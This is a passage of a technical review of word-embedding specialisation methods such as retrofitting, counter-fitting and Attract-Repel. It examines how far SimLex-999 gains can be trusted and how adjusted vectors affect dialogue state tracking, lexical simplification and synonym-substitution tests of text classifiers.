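The direction of these results is plausible because, under the formula, false links pull unrelated words together. Their sizes are much less certain. The researchers ran each condition three times, with 19 questions for the financial documents and 50 for the legislation. The paper's example answers start from scores of 0.17 to 0.19, and if these are typical, a change of 5% is less than 0.01 on the quality scale. The largest reported gains, an average of 33.8% on questions about quantities, come from three questions.

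Some of the published graph statistics are also inconsistent. The two cleaned graphs have the same size, 532 words and 2,508 links, although they come from very different collections. The cleaning removes the hashtag sign but keeps the word. That alone would not change which words are side by side, so it is unclear why 93% of the links disappeared. The paper recommends treating a graph as noisy if its density, the share of all possible links that are present, exceeds 0.05. It gives the raw graph a density of 0.171, but its own formula gives 0.017, about the same as the cleaned graph's 0.018. Density would therefore not have revealed the problem, but the average number of links per word would have, since it was 49 in the raw graph and, by the paper's formula, 9 in the cleaned one.

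### Length, crowding and shared directions

Few studies measure the overall shape of the space. Arora and colleagues found that vectors moved an average distance of 32.1 from their original positions after retrofitting, 33.0 after counter-fitting, 32.1 after LEAR and 1.1 after LexSub. The first three figures are surprisingly close, given how differently the methods move words. Retrofitting does not move unlisted words at all, and Jo and Choi found that WordNet contains only 55,388 of the 400,000 words in this GloVe vocabulary. One possible explanation is that all three programs first rescale the vectors to a common length, in which case the distances mostly measure the rescaling. They are therefore weak evidence of how much each method distorts the space.

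Retrofitting shortens the vectors of listed words, as in the earlier two-synonym example. If ten synonyms have vectors of length 1 with cosines of 0.5 between them, and the lexicon links them all, their vectors shrink to a length of about 0.81. Unlisted words keep their length, so they gain influence when a program adds up the vectors of a sentence. *Novel Ranking-Based Lexical Similarity Measure for Word Embedding* (2017) describes a variant that scales vectors to length 1 before averaging, so the update rotates a word's vector instead of shifting it. Counter-fitting steps are at right angles to the vector being moved, so each one lengthens it slightly unless the program rescales it.

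Jo and Choi looked at crowding around individual words. In their GloVe vectors, the tenth nearest neighbour of "love" had a cosine of 0.71 before retrofitting and 0.75 afterwards, and "like", "feel", "wish" and "enjoy" entered the top ten. "Soo", a misspelling that the lexicon does not list, kept nearly all its neighbours at the same cosines. Their plots of the 100 nearest words show the same contrast, with tight groups of synonyms around "love". They made the plots with t-SNE, which preserves neighbours better than distances, so how tight a group looks does not measure how close its words are in the vector space.

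Across many words, the neighbourhood scores that Arora and colleagues used to evaluate LexSub also measure how much of a word's neighbourhood is taken up by words from the lexicon. They rose from 0.15 for the original vectors to 0.26 after retrofitting, 0.31 after counter-fitting and 0.43 after LEAR. For more general terms, the scores in the same order were 0.08, 0.20, 0.32 and 0.34. The scored pairs are largely the ones the methods trained on, so the scores measure how strongly each method applied its constraints, not how well the new neighbourhoods reflect meaning in general.

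The papers that introduced retrofitting (Faruqui and colleagues) and counter-fitting (Mrkšić and colleagues) include no measurement of how evenly the vectors spread over the available directions. The retrofitting formula predicts that unrelated words become more similar if the vectors share a common direction, because averaging synonyms keeps the shared part intact and shrinks the parts in which they differ. For example, suppose unrelated words have a cosine of 0.3 because of this shared direction, and two of them each have one synonym at a cosine of 0.6. Retrofitting raises the cosine between those two words to 0.36, although no chain of links connects them. Subtracting the average vector before retrofitting would remove most of this effect.

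The two papers also did not count hubs, which are words that appear among the nearest neighbours of an unusually large number of other words and can crowd out better matches in a search. Vectors near the middle of a group tend to become hubs, and retrofitting moves words with many links toward the middle of their neighbours. Words with many senses or very general meanings are therefore the most likely to become hubs, but confirming this would require counting how often each word appears in other words' neighbour lists before and after the adjustment.

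## How far the word-similarity gains can be trusted

Attract-Repel raised the SimLex-999 score of GloVe vectors from 0.41 to 0.69, but its constraints already contained most of the words in the benchmark. The constraints also record nearly the same thing as the benchmark's ratings. Hill and colleagues showed raters synonyms such as "cup" and "mug" instead of a formal definition of similarity, and told them, when unsure, to consider how close a pair came to being synonymous. A synonym list records the same judgment as a yes or no. The higher score could therefore mean that the vectors represent meaning better in general, or only that the word lists match the ratings.

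### Listed words and listed pairs

Vulić and colleagues used constraints that cover only about a sixth of the vocabulary, but 93.7% of the words in SimLex-999 and 87.2% of those in SimVerb-3500. Coverage is higher on the benchmarks because their words are common, and lexicons cover common words best. Gerz and colleagues count 677 of the 827 verbs in SimVerb-3500 among the most frequent quarter of verbs in the British National Corpus.

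These percentages count words, not pairs. Suppose a lexicon links "cheap" to "inexpensive" and "expensive" to "costly", and the test pair is "cheap" and "expensive". Both test words are listed, but no constraint links them to each other, so the method has to get their relation right indirectly. If the lexicon also lists them as antonyms, it supplies that relation directly.

Vulić and colleagues do not report how many test pairs are also constraints, but the WordNet labels that come with SimVerb-3500 allow a rough estimate for that benchmark. According to *Permutation invariant matrix statistics and computational language tasks* (2022), the labels mark 306 pairs as synonyms and 111 as antonyms. A constraint list containing all of WordNet's synonyms and antonyms would include these 417 pairs, which are 12% of the test.

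Even 12% of the pairs can change the score a good deal, because the Spearman correlation depends on squared rank errors. If $e$ is a pair's rank error as a fraction of the length of the list, then

$$\rho\approx 1-6\cdot\text{mean}(e^2)$$

Suppose the original vectors rank every listed antonym pair too high by 80% of the list, and every listed synonym pair too low by 30%. Correcting all 417 pairs would then raise ρ by about

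$$6\,(0.032\cdot 0.8^2+0.087\cdot 0.3^2)\approx 0.17$$

The antonyms make up 3% of the test but contribute 0.12 of this. Vulić and Korhonen's lists from WordNet and Roget's thesaurus raised the SimVerb-3500 score of skip-gram vectors by 0.42. With these invented errors, the listed pairs would explain about two fifths of that gain, and the rest would have to come from unlisted pairs. The counter-fitting results also suggest that both kinds of pairs contribute, since three of the eight corrected SimLex-999 pairs were constraints and five were not.

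### Vectors that start from random numbers

In 2017, Mrkšić and colleagues tested how much of the score the lexicon could produce without any text. They ran Attract-Repel on vectors of random numbers and compared the results with those for skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia. The table shows SimLex-999 scores, with the newer ratings for English.

| | English | German | Italian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
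| Random vectors | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Random, constraints from the same language | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Random, cross-lingual constraints added | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia vectors | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Wikipedia, constraints from the same language | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Wikipedia, cross-lingual constraints added | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

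On SimLex-999, English vectors score 0.32 from text alone, 0.54 from the constraints alone and 0.61 from both, so text adds only 0.07 to the constraints. The separate scores add up to far more than 0.61, so the two sources must partly supply the same information, and there is no unique way to divide the gain between them. With cross-lingual constraints, the English score is 0.66 whether or not the vectors start from text, so text adds no measurable gain on SimLex-999.

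A program can score 0.54 without distinguishing fine degrees of similarity. Suppose it is given only the set of test pairs that people rate highest, a fraction $p$ of the total. If it ranks those pairs above the rest and orders each group at random, its expected correlation is about $3p(1-p)$, or 0.56 if $p$ is a quarter. A yes-or-no list that correctly identified the top quarter of the pairs could therefore do as well as the random-start vectors.

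The experiment also shows that SimLex-999 scores are a poor measure of the rest of the vocabulary. When the vectors start out random and the constraints cover a sixth of the words, the other words keep meaningless vectors. Such a space would be useless for most software, but few SimLex-999 words fall outside the constraints, so this has little effect on the score.

Text matters more in the other three languages than in English. Starting from vectors trained on text, instead of random ones, raises the score by 0.15 in German, 0.17 in Russian and 0.24 in Italian. One reason is that these languages have shorter constraint lists. Mrkšić and colleagues had 640,000 synonym pairs for English but only 159,000 for Italian, 135,000 for German and 48,000 for Russian. A word without constraints keeps its random vector, so its cosines with other words are noise. The German list covers 64.8% of the test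 words. If the unlisted words were spread evenly, only about 42% of the test pairs would have both words in the list.

The quality of the list may explain the Italian result. Coverage does not, since the constraints include nearly all the Italian test words. Counter-fitting with synonyms alone lowered the Italian score from 0.36 to 0.29 and the German score from 0.28 to 0.24, but raised the Russian score from 0.38 to 0.46. For Russian, Mrkšić and colleagues used the M edition of PPDB, which is smaller and cleaner than the XL edition they used for the other languages. A cleaner list would also explain why the short Russian list does better than the Italian one from a random start. Vectors learned from text can partly make up for a noisy list, because falsely paired words tend to start further apart than true synonyms, whereas from a random start both kinds of pair begin equally far apart.

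*Non-distributional Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui and Dyer, 2015) builds word vectors from lexicons without using word contexts. Each vector has 172,418 positions, and each position stands for one fact from a lexicon, such as belonging to a certain WordNet synonym set or having a positive connotation. A word's vector has a 1 in every position whose fact applies to the word, 34 on average, and a 0 everywhere else. The paper also compresses these vectors to 300 numbers and, separately, joins the full vectors end to end with skip-gram vectors.

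| Vectors | SimLex-999 | WordSim-353 | RG-65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.436 | 0.656 | 0.728 |
| Lexicon facts | 0.566 | 0.446 | 0.778 |
| Lexicon facts, compressed | 0.578 | 0.454 | 0.670 |
| Lexicon facts joined with skip-gram | 0.555 | 0.671 | 0.805 |

Adding the skip-gram vectors to the lexicon facts slightly lowered the SimLex-999 score but raised the WordSim-353 score by more than 0.2. So SimLex-999 scores depend mostly on the lexicon, and WordSim-353 scores mostly on text. This agrees with the random-start result, although the two studies used different methods and lexicons.

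### Settings chosen on the test set

All these methods require researchers to choose settings such as margins, batch sizes and weights. If they try many combinations and keep the one with the best SimLex-999 score, that score is partly the result of the search. They should choose the settings on other data and use SimLex-999 only once, at the end.

The best-known Paragram vectors did not follow this rule, and *Charagram* (Wieting, Bansal and colleagues, 2016) shows how much the choice of tuning dataset can matter. Its model builds a word's vector by adding up vectors for the letter sequences in it, which are trained on PPDB pairs. The paper compares this model with two neural networks that also process words letter by letter, choosing each model's settings once on SimLex-999 and once on WordSim-353. The table shows the SimLex-999 scores, with the 2015 Paragram vectors added for comparison.

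| Model | Settings chosen on SimLex-999 | Settings chosen on WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|
| Paragram, 300 numbers | 0.685 | 0.667 |
| Charagram | 0.633 | 0.600 |
| Recurrent network over letters | 0.545 | 0.488 |
| Convolutional network over letters | 0.306 | 0.167 |

Choosing settings on SimLex-999 instead of WordSim-353 added between 0.02 and 0.14 to the SimLex-999 score. Not all of this gain is overfitting, because WordSim-353 measures relatedness, so different settings do best on it. Overfitting could be separated from this difference between the datasets if SimLex-999 had a fixed split into development and test pairs, as SimVerb-3500 does.

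Wieting and colleagues wrote in 2016 that counter-fitting's score of 0.74 was not comparable with their own, because counter-fitting had started from the tuned Paragram vectors. A year later, Mrkšić and colleagues accepted the objection and applied it to their own earlier work. They chose the settings for Attract-Repel, including the edition of PPDB, by the score on WordSim-353 and its translations. Attract-Repel's 0.751 on the original SimLex-999 ratings can fairly be compared with Charagram's best score of 0.706, because Charagram's settings were also chosen on WordSim-353.

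The objection weakens the claim that 0.74 is a record, but not the comparison of counter-fitted with unadjusted Paragram vectors. Both started from the same tuned vectors, so the gain from 0.69 to 0.74 came from counter-fitting. Because of the same objection, Attract-Repel's 0.01 lead over counter-fitted Paragram understates its advantage.

### Comparing models with people

Human agreement on SimLex-999 is 0.67 between two raters but 0.78 between one rater and the mean rating. Researchers have used both figures as the ceiling for model scores. The gap between the two measures varies by benchmark.

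| Benchmark | Two raters | Rater and mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| SimVerb-3500 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| SimLex-999 in Croatian | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| SimLex-999 in Hebrew | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Whether some models match human performance depends on how human agreement is measured. In 2015, Wieting and colleagues reported that their 300-dimensional Paragram vectors reached human-level performance on both SimLex-999 and WordSim-353. For SimLex-999, they compared the vectors' score of 0.685 with the agreement between two raters, 0.67. For WordSim-353, they compared a score of 0.769 with the agreement between a rater and the mean, 0.756. They noted this mismatch, and their 2016 paper used a human figure of 0.78 for SimLex-999, which is higher than the vectors' 0.685.

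Hill and colleagues had raised the argument for the second, fairer measure when discussing WordSim-353, but for SimLex-999 they reported only the agreement between two raters. *Multi-SimLex* (2020), a set of similarity benchmarks in several languages, also treats agreement with the mean as arguably the better upper bound.

Even 0.78 is only the score of a typical rater, and a model could in principle do better. If raters share one underlying judgement and differ only by independent noise, two raters who correlate at $r$ each correlate with that judgement at $\sqrt r$. The mean of $k$ raters correlates with it at

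$$\sqrt{\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

At least 36 raters judged each SimLex-999 pair, and with $r=0.67$ the formula gives 0.99. A model that captured the shared judgement exactly would therefore score about 0.99. Raters also differ systematically, so the true limit is probably lower than 0.99, but it is not 0.67 or 0.78.

The agreement figures also depend on which raters the researchers kept. Hill and colleagues excluded 99 of their 500 raters, mostly because their ratings agreed too little with everyone else's. Some were probably careless, but others may have understood similarity differently.

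Vulić and Korhonen's best Attract-Repel vectors score 0.791, slightly above the human score of 0.78. This is not good evidence that the vectors represent word meanings as well as a person does, because the constraints included many of the relations that the raters judged.

### Noise, word senses and applications

In 2016, a year after publishing retrofitting, Faruqui criticised the kind of test on which its evaluation had mostly relied. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016), in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, noted that researchers rarely test whether the difference between two scores is statistically significant. A rough standard error for a correlation on $n$ pairs is

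$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

The standard error is 0.016 for a score of 0.7 on SimLex-999, about 0.055 for a score of 0.75 on RG-65, and 0.13 for a score of 0.55 on the 30 Spanish pairs used to test retrofitting. Retrofitting's gain of 0.05 in Spanish is therefore well within sampling error, while Attract-Repel's gain of 0.28 on SimLex-999 is far outside it. The difference between two models tested on the same pairs is usually less uncertain than these standard errors suggest, because the models tend to make errors on the same pairs. Steiger's test, which Faruqui and colleagues recommend, takes this into account.

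They also point out that most benchmarks assume each word has a single sense. WordSim-353 gives "bank" and "money" 8.5 out of 10, which would penalise a vector that represented the bank of a river. Hill and colleagues reduced the problem in SimLex-999 by keeping only words used as the same part of speech at least 75% of the time, and they argue that the second word of a pair usually makes the sense clear. But this filter also makes SimLex-999 easier than ordinary text for methods that give each spelling one vector.

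The cosine between two word vectors also partly reflects how common the words are, whatever their meanings. Faruqui and colleagues cite a finding that a word's 1,000 nearest neighbours have an average frequency rank of about 1,000 times the word's own rank to the power 0.17. That is about 2,200 for the 100th most common word and about 4,800 for the 10,000th.

The most general objection is that the scores are a poor guide to usefulness. Faruqui and colleagues report that studies found no strong correlation between word-similarity scores and results in text classification, parsing or sentiment analysis. In the counter-fitting experiments, starting from Paragram vectors gave a much higher SimLex-999 score but no better dialogue tracking overall. *A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods* (2018) traces such criticism back to at least 1999, and *Just Rank* (2022) objects that these tests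 define similarity too vaguely and are not directly relevant to applications.

*Just Rank* proposes a test that uses only highly similar pairs and looks at the space close to each word. This would suit a program that collects rephrasings of "expensive", because such a program uses only the nearest words. Whether "expensive" has a cosine of 0.05 or 0.15 with "violin" makes no difference to that program, but differences between dissimilar pairs like this one affect the SimLex-999 score.

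### Why overlap is not simply cheating

Specialisation is meant to put known facts into the vectors. A restaurant system that keeps "cheap" apart from "expensive" is useful even if it does so only because WordNet lists them as antonyms. Vulić and colleagues therefore call the hold-out setting "synthetic" and the setting with all constraints "real-life", since a designer would have no reason to leave out constraints. High scores in the real-life setting show that a method can apply a lexicon without losing too much other information. Gains in the hold-out setting, such as the 0.2 that post-specialisation added for GloVe, show that the lexicon can also improve the vectors of words it does not list.

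SimLex-999 is still easier than real use because so few of its words are missing from the constraints. In the restaurant dialogues on which Vulić and colleagues tested their vectors, 36.3% of the words were missing, compared with 6.3% in SimLex-999. Results with all constraints therefore probably overstate what a designer can expect on a vocabulary like that of the dialogues, while results in the hold-out setting probably understate it.

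## Where adjusted vectors improved applications

Researchers have tested adjusted vectors most often on dialogue state tracking, the part of a dialogue system that records what the user wants. The designer of a restaurant system lists slots, such as price, area and food, and the values each can take. After every turn, the tracker updates the value of each slot as needed. In a 2017 example from Mrkšić and colleagues, a user asks for "something fancy", which means price = expensive. The user then says "downtown" and asks for Korean food, which adds area = centre and food = Korean. The centre has no Korean restaurants, so the user asks about Japanese ones, and the tracker has to change the food but keep the other two values.

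The usual score is joint goal accuracy, the percentage of turns at which the tracker has all of the user's goals right. This is strict because goals carry over from turn to turn. If the tracker interprets "inexpensive" as "expensive" in the first turn, every later turn also counts as wrong until the price comes up again.

### Dictionaries of rephrasings

Many dialogue state trackers of the mid-2010s looked for the exact names of slots and values, so they missed "pricey" for "expensive" and even "moderately" for "moderate". Designers compensated with dictionaries of rephrasings, which take a lot of work to write by hand. In their 2016 paper on counter-fitting, Mrkšić and colleagues generated the dictionaries from word vectors. They first counter-fitted the vectors with the general synonym and antonym lists and with antonym constraints between all the values of a slot. They then accepted every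 word within a certain radius of a value, such as "expensive", as a rephrasing of it. To choose the radius, they built a dictionary and trained a tracker for each candidate, and kept the radius whose tracker did best on development dialogues.

| Source of the dictionary | Restaurants | Tourist information |
|---|---|---|
| No dictionary | 68.6 | 60.5 |
| GloVe | 72.5 | 60.9 |
| GloVe, counter-fitted | 73.4 | 62.8 |
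| Paragram | 73.2 | 61.5 |
| Paragram, counter-fitted | 73.5 | 61.9 |

For restaurants, most of the gain came from having a dictionary at all. Unadjusted GloVe vectors added 3.9 points, and counter-fitting them added another 0.9. Opposites probably do more damage than these scores show, because the search for the best radius can settle on a small one that excludes "inexpensive" along with some genuine rephrasings. For tourist information, unadjusted GloVe vectors hardly helped, and counter-fitting them added 1.9 points. However, that test has only 225 dialogues, and counter-fitting the Paragram vectors added just 0.4 points on it.

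The restaurant dialogues also left little for any dictionary to improve, because users soon adapted their vocabulary to a system that didn't understand much. *Neural Belief Tracker* (2016) reports that a handwritten dictionary with only three rephrasings raised a similar tracker's score from 69.1 to 72.9 on these dialogues, about as much as the whole GloVe dictionary did. Users wrote more freely in WOZ 2.0, a collection of 1,200 typed dialogues in which a person played the part of the system. There, the paper reports, a handwritten dictionary of 38 rephrasings raised the score from 70.8 to 83.7.

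### A tracker that works on word vectors alone

The Neural Belief Tracker needs no dictionary. It goes through all the slots and values, and for each one, such as price = cheap, it estimates the probability that the user has just expressed it. One network turns the word vectors of the user's sentence into a single vector $r$. A learned layer turns the vectors for "price" and "cheap" into a vector $c$ of the same length. The tracker then multiplies the two position by position,

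$$d=r\otimes c$$

and further layers turn $d$, together with the system's last question, into a yes or a no.

The vectors from the earlier post-specialisation example show why close opposites cause trouble here. Suppose we leave out the learned layers and the user says "pricey", with the vector (0.85, 0.25). Multiplying it element by element by "cheap" (0.9, −0.2) gives (0.77, −0.05), and by "expensive" (0.9, 0.2) gives (0.77, 0.05). The next layer has to tell the two candidates apart by a difference of 0.1 in the second position. After the adjustment, the products are (0.24, −0.31) and (0.24, 0.31), and the difference is about six times as large. The learned layers could magnify the small difference, but they would have to learn from the training dialogues which directions matter.

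Training changes these layers and leaves the word vectors fixed. The tracker can therefore handle "pricey" even if the word never occurred in the training dialogues, because its vector still lies next to that of "expensive". If training moved "expensive", "pricey" would stay in place, and the two words might no longer match. Because the tracker relies on this closeness, it can also wrongly match "northern" to "south" if the vectors place opposites side by side.

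The researchers ran the tracker with three sets of vectors, and these are its joint goal accuracies:

| Vectors | Restaurants (spoken) | WOZ 2.0 (typed) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.2 | 81.2 |
| GloVe | 69.0 | 80.1 |
| Paragram | 73.4 | 84.2 |

Paragram vectors perform significantly better than GloVe and random vectors on both datasets. On WOZ 2.0, GloVe does no better than random vectors. Random vectors can do well because each word still has its own vector, so the tracker can learn individual rephrasings that occur in the 600 training dialogues. The researchers suggest that GloVe's useful information about meaning is offset by the harm from antonyms lying close together.

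The Paragram result does not quite prove this, because Paragram was trained without antonym pairs and some of its 4.1-point lead over GloVe could come from drawing synonyms together. A run with antonym constraints alone would help separate the two explanations.

### Three languages, and a rival with a low SimLex-999 score

In 2017, Mrkšić and colleagues had WOZ 2.0 translated into Italian and German and ran the tracker with vectors from Attract-Repel. The last row of the table shows the best of five bilingual vector spaces built by other methods.

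| Vectors | English | Italian | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 77.6 | 71.2 | 46.6 |
| Attract-Repel, one language | 80.9 | 72.7 | 52.4 |
| Attract-Repel, cross-lingual constraints | 80.3 | 75.3 | 55.7 |
| The same, one tracker trained on all three languages | 82.8 | 77.1 | 57.7 |
| Best rival bilingual space | 81.6 | 71.8 | 50.5 |

Attract-Repel improved tracking in all three languages, but larger gains on SimLex-999 did not always mean larger gains in tracking. With constraints from a single language, German gained least on SimLex-999 (0.15) and most in tracking (5.8 points), while English gained 0.33 on SimLex-999 and 3.3 points in tracking. Adding cross-lingual constraints raised the English SimLex-999 score further but slightly lowered the tracking score.

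The English vectors in the rival space, which Vulić and Korhonen built in 2016, score only 0.32 on SimLex-999, the same as the unadjusted vectors. But the tracker reached 81.6 in English with the rival vectors, more than with either set of Attract-Repel vectors. In Italian and German, the Attract-Repel vectors did better. Mrkšić and colleagues concluded that large gains on SimLex-999 do not always bring large gains in applications.

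Cross-lingual vectors let one dialogue tracker learn from English, Italian and German dialogues together, a benefit that SimLex-999 does not measure. Once "costoso" lies near "expensive", the tracker can compare an Italian sentence directly with the English names of the values. Training on all three languages added about 2 points in each, even though the Italian and German dialogues are translations of the English ones and so add only new wording. The gain was largest when the English dialogues supplemented only a few Italian or German ones.

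Later work shows how much these results depend on the starting vectors. *Fully Statistical Neural Belief Tracking* (Mrkšić and Vulić, 2018) replaced the tracker's hand-tuned rule for combining evidence from the latest turn with its earlier estimate. The new rule uses four learned numbers, which set how much weight to give the latest turn and the earlier estimate for the value in question and for its competitors. The paper compared unadjusted vectors with Paragram vectors in English and with morph-fitted vectors in Italian and German.

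| | Hand-tuned rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| English, GloVe | 80.1 | 81.8 |
| English, Paragram | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| Italian, unadjusted | 74.2 | 73.7 |
| Italian, morph-fitted | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| German, unadjusted | 60.6 | 61.5 |
| German, morph-fitted | 66.3 | 68.1 |

The adjusted vectors score higher in every comparison, by 1.8 to 6.6 points, so the benefit does not depend on one update rule. But the German tracker now scores 60.6 with unadjusted vectors, up from 46.6 a year earlier. The new German vectors came from skip-gram with a large vocabulary, which probably helps in a language with many compounds and inflected forms. If the vectors account for most of the difference, better unadjusted vectors added about 14 points in German, compared with the 9.1 points that Attract-Repel with cross-lingual constraints had added to the weaker set.

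### Tracking with unlisted words

Attract-Repel left the vectors of more than a third of the words in the English dialogues unchanged because its constraints do not include those words. Vulić and colleagues adjusted these vectors too, using the functions learned in post-specialisation. They ran the tracker once with all the constraints and once without the constraints that contain a word from the dialogues.

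| Vectors | English, words held out | English, all constraints | German, all constraints | Italian, all constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 79.7 | 79.7 | 48.7 | 61.8 |
| Attract-Repel | 79.7 | 81.7 | 53.5 | 63.4 |
| With a linear function | 81.5 | 81.8 | 53.3 | 63.3 |
| With a network | 82.7 | 83.5 | 53.8 | 64.7 |

In English, adding the network raises the gain from 2.0 points with Attract-Repel alone to 3.8 points. Together, they remove almost a fifth of the tracker's errors. The network added almost nothing on SimLex-999, where nearly all the words are in the synonym and antonym lists.

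More surprisingly, the network reached 82.7 in the held-out column, with no constraints on any word in the dialogues, while Attract-Repel reached 81.7 with all of them. This may be because the network moves every word in the dialogues by the same rule, whereas Attract-Repel moves only about two thirds of them, so some pairs of synonyms end up further apart than before. In German, however, the network scored only 49.6 with the words held out, against 53.5 for Attract-Repel with all the constraints.

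Other ways of reaching the unlisted words gave similar results on the same English dialogues. Glavaš and Vulić scored 81.6 with explicit retrofitting, the same as Attract-Repel. Ponti and colleagues scored 83.6 with a discriminator, compared with 82.9 for the plain network with the same word lists. These are averages over five training runs, and a difference of 0.7 is too small to favor either method. Ponti and colleagues also applied their English-trained function to Italian and German vectors, without any constraints in those languages. Tracking improved from 68.1 to 71.4 in Italian and from 62.1 to 65.1 in German.

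### Replacing difficult words with simpler ones

Lexical simplification replaces uncommon words with common synonyms, to help children, language learners or people with aphasia, for example. Opposites do obvious damage here, because a wrong word goes straight into the text. Glavaš and Štajner (2015), in *Simplifying Lexical Simplification*, introduced a program called Light-LS that needs only word vectors and a large amount of ordinary text. For each noun, verb, adjective and adverb, it works as follows:

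1. Find the ten words with the most similar vectors, leaving out other forms of the same word.
2. Rank these candidates by their similarity to the original word, by their similarity to the words around it, by how common they are, and by how likely the resulting word sequence is according to a language model.
3. Pick the candidate with the best average rank.
4. Replace the original word only if the candidate is more common, and give the candidate the right grammatical form.

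To measure how common a word is, the program uses its information content,

$$ic(w)=-\log\frac{freq(w)+1}{\sum_{w'}(freq(w')+1)}$$

where $freq$ counts occurrences in Google's collection of digitised books. If "arid" occurred 1,000 times and "dry" 50,000 times, the information content of "dry" would be lower by $\log 50$, or 3.9, and "dry" would count as the simpler word.

Most of these tests do not filter out antonyms. "Cool" fits into a sentence about water temperature as well as "warm" does, goes with the same surrounding words and is just as ordinary. Only the similarity between the two vectors could rule it out, and in GloVe that similarity is high. Light-LS replaced "warm" with "cool" in the sentence "Water temperatures remained warm enough for development". In another example from the paper, it changed a Swiss city that "refused to send troops" into one that "asked to send troops",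 which nearly reverses the meaning.

Two people rated the program's output on 80 sentences, on a scale from 1 to 5. The output scored 4.13 for meaning preservation, compared with 4.71 for simplifications written by people. On the sentences that the program had changed, it scored 3.75. Glavaš and Štajner traced most of the changes in meaning to GloVe's failure to separate synonyms from related words and opposites.

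Three later papers tested adjusted vectors in Light-LS on 500 sentences, each with one marked word for which 50 people had suggested simpler replacements. Accuracy is the percentage of marked words that Light-LS replaced with one of these suggestions.

| Vectors | GloVe | fastText | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 66.0 | 57.8 | 56.0 |
| Attract-Repel | 67.6 | 69.8 | 64.4 |
| Post-specialisation | 72.3 | 74.3 | 70.9 |
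| Explicit retrofitting | 73.8 | 71.2 | 68.4 |
| With a discriminator | 71.7 | 73.9 | 72.1 |

These are the largest gains in any application covered here, up to 16.5 points for fastText. For GloVe, Attract-Repel alone added only 1.6 points, or eight sentences, while the methods that also move unlisted words added 6 to 8. The constraints cover only 59.6% of the marked words and their suggested replacements, which helps to explain the difference. The lower three rows differ by at most 4 points, in no consistent order. Attract-Repel's ranking against the others is also less certain than it looks, because all three papers report the same three scores for it even though they do not all use the same word lists.

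Attract-Repel helped GloVe more than the accuracy scores show, because a wrong replacement is worse for the reader than no replacement. With unadjusted GloVe vectors, the program replaced 94.0% of the marked words. It replaced 66.0% correctly and the other 28.0% with a word that none of the 50 people had suggested. That second share fell to 19.4% with Attract-Repel and to 15.3% with post-specialisation. Some of these words may still be acceptable synonyms.

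The choice of ordinary vectors also matters in simplification. Glavaš and Štajner had scored 68.2 on these sentences with a smaller set of GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and news. Attract-Repel scored slightly lower starting from the larger web-trained set, but post-specialisation and explicit retrofitting scored higher.

Glavaš and Vulić's examples show that adjusted vectors can still replace a word with its opposite. For "retained" in a sentence about a storm that "retained its strength", the unadjusted vectors produced "lost" and both adjusted sets produced "preserved". For "arid" in "arid, desert climate", the unadjusted vectors produced "subtropical", explicit retrofitting produced "dry", and Attract-Repel produced "humid". All three papers report only automatic scores, so it is not known how readers would rate the meaning of the new sentences.

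Simplification also improved in Italian without Italian constraints. Ponti and colleagues applied their English-trained function to Italian vectors, and accuracy rose from 30.8 to 39.2.

### Allowed swaps in tests of text classifiers

Counter-fitted vectors have also been used in research on the robustness of text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. A typical test takes a review that the classifier labels correctly, replaces some words with synonyms and checks whether the label changes. The test is valid only if the replacements keep the meaning. If any close neighbour in GloVe counted as a synonym, "a good film" could become "a bad film", and a classifier that correctly changed its label would be counted as fooled.

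Researchers therefore took the list of allowed swaps from counter-fitted GloVe vectors. In *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020), the allowed replacements for a word $w$ are

$$S(w,\delta)=\{\hat w\in D:\lVert\hat w-w\rVert_2\le\delta\},\qquad\delta=0.5$$

where $D$ is the vocabulary and the double bars denote straight-line distance. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.875. In *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (2022), the definition also limits the list to a fixed number of nearest words, following work by Jia and colleagues from 2019.

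Even short lists of allowed swaps produce far too many texts to try. With eight swaps for each word, a 20-word sentence has $9^{20}$ versions, or about $10^{19}$. Attacks therefore use shortcuts, such as finding the most damaging swap for each word separately and then making these swaps one at a time until the label changes.

Jia and colleagues tried to prove that no harmful version of a text exists, which a failed search for one cannot do. Researchers call such a proof a certified defence. For each position in the text, their method finds the lowest and highest value that each coordinate of the word vector can take over all the allowed swaps, then works out the range of outputs the classifier can produce. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case, no combination of the allowed swaps can change the prediction.

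Such a guarantee doesn't cover true synonyms missing from the list, and if the list contains a false synonym, the defence trains the classifier to ignore a real difference in meaning. The neighbours that counter-fitting produced in 2016, such as "afford" for "expensive" and "BBC" for "British", suggest that false synonyms are common enough to matter. If "BBC" falls within the radius, "a British actor" can become "a BBC actor".

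*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports a study in which crowd workers judged word replacements from four attacks, both as isolated pairs and inside fragments of text. Some workers accepted even "good" and "bad" as a match, so the researchers added a note that the question was whether the meaning stayed the same, not whether both words fitted the same context. WordSim-353 raters also treated opposites as similar, but their instructions told them to.

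They concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks did not preserve the meaning. The figure is so high partly because an attack usually swaps several words, and one bad swap is enough to spoil the text. If 70% of swaps were acceptable, only 17% of texts with five swaps would have no bad ones. Not all four attacks take their swaps from counter-fitted vectors, so the figure does not measure counter-fitting alone. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) likewise found that widely used substitution methods often propose words that are ungrammatical or change the meaning.

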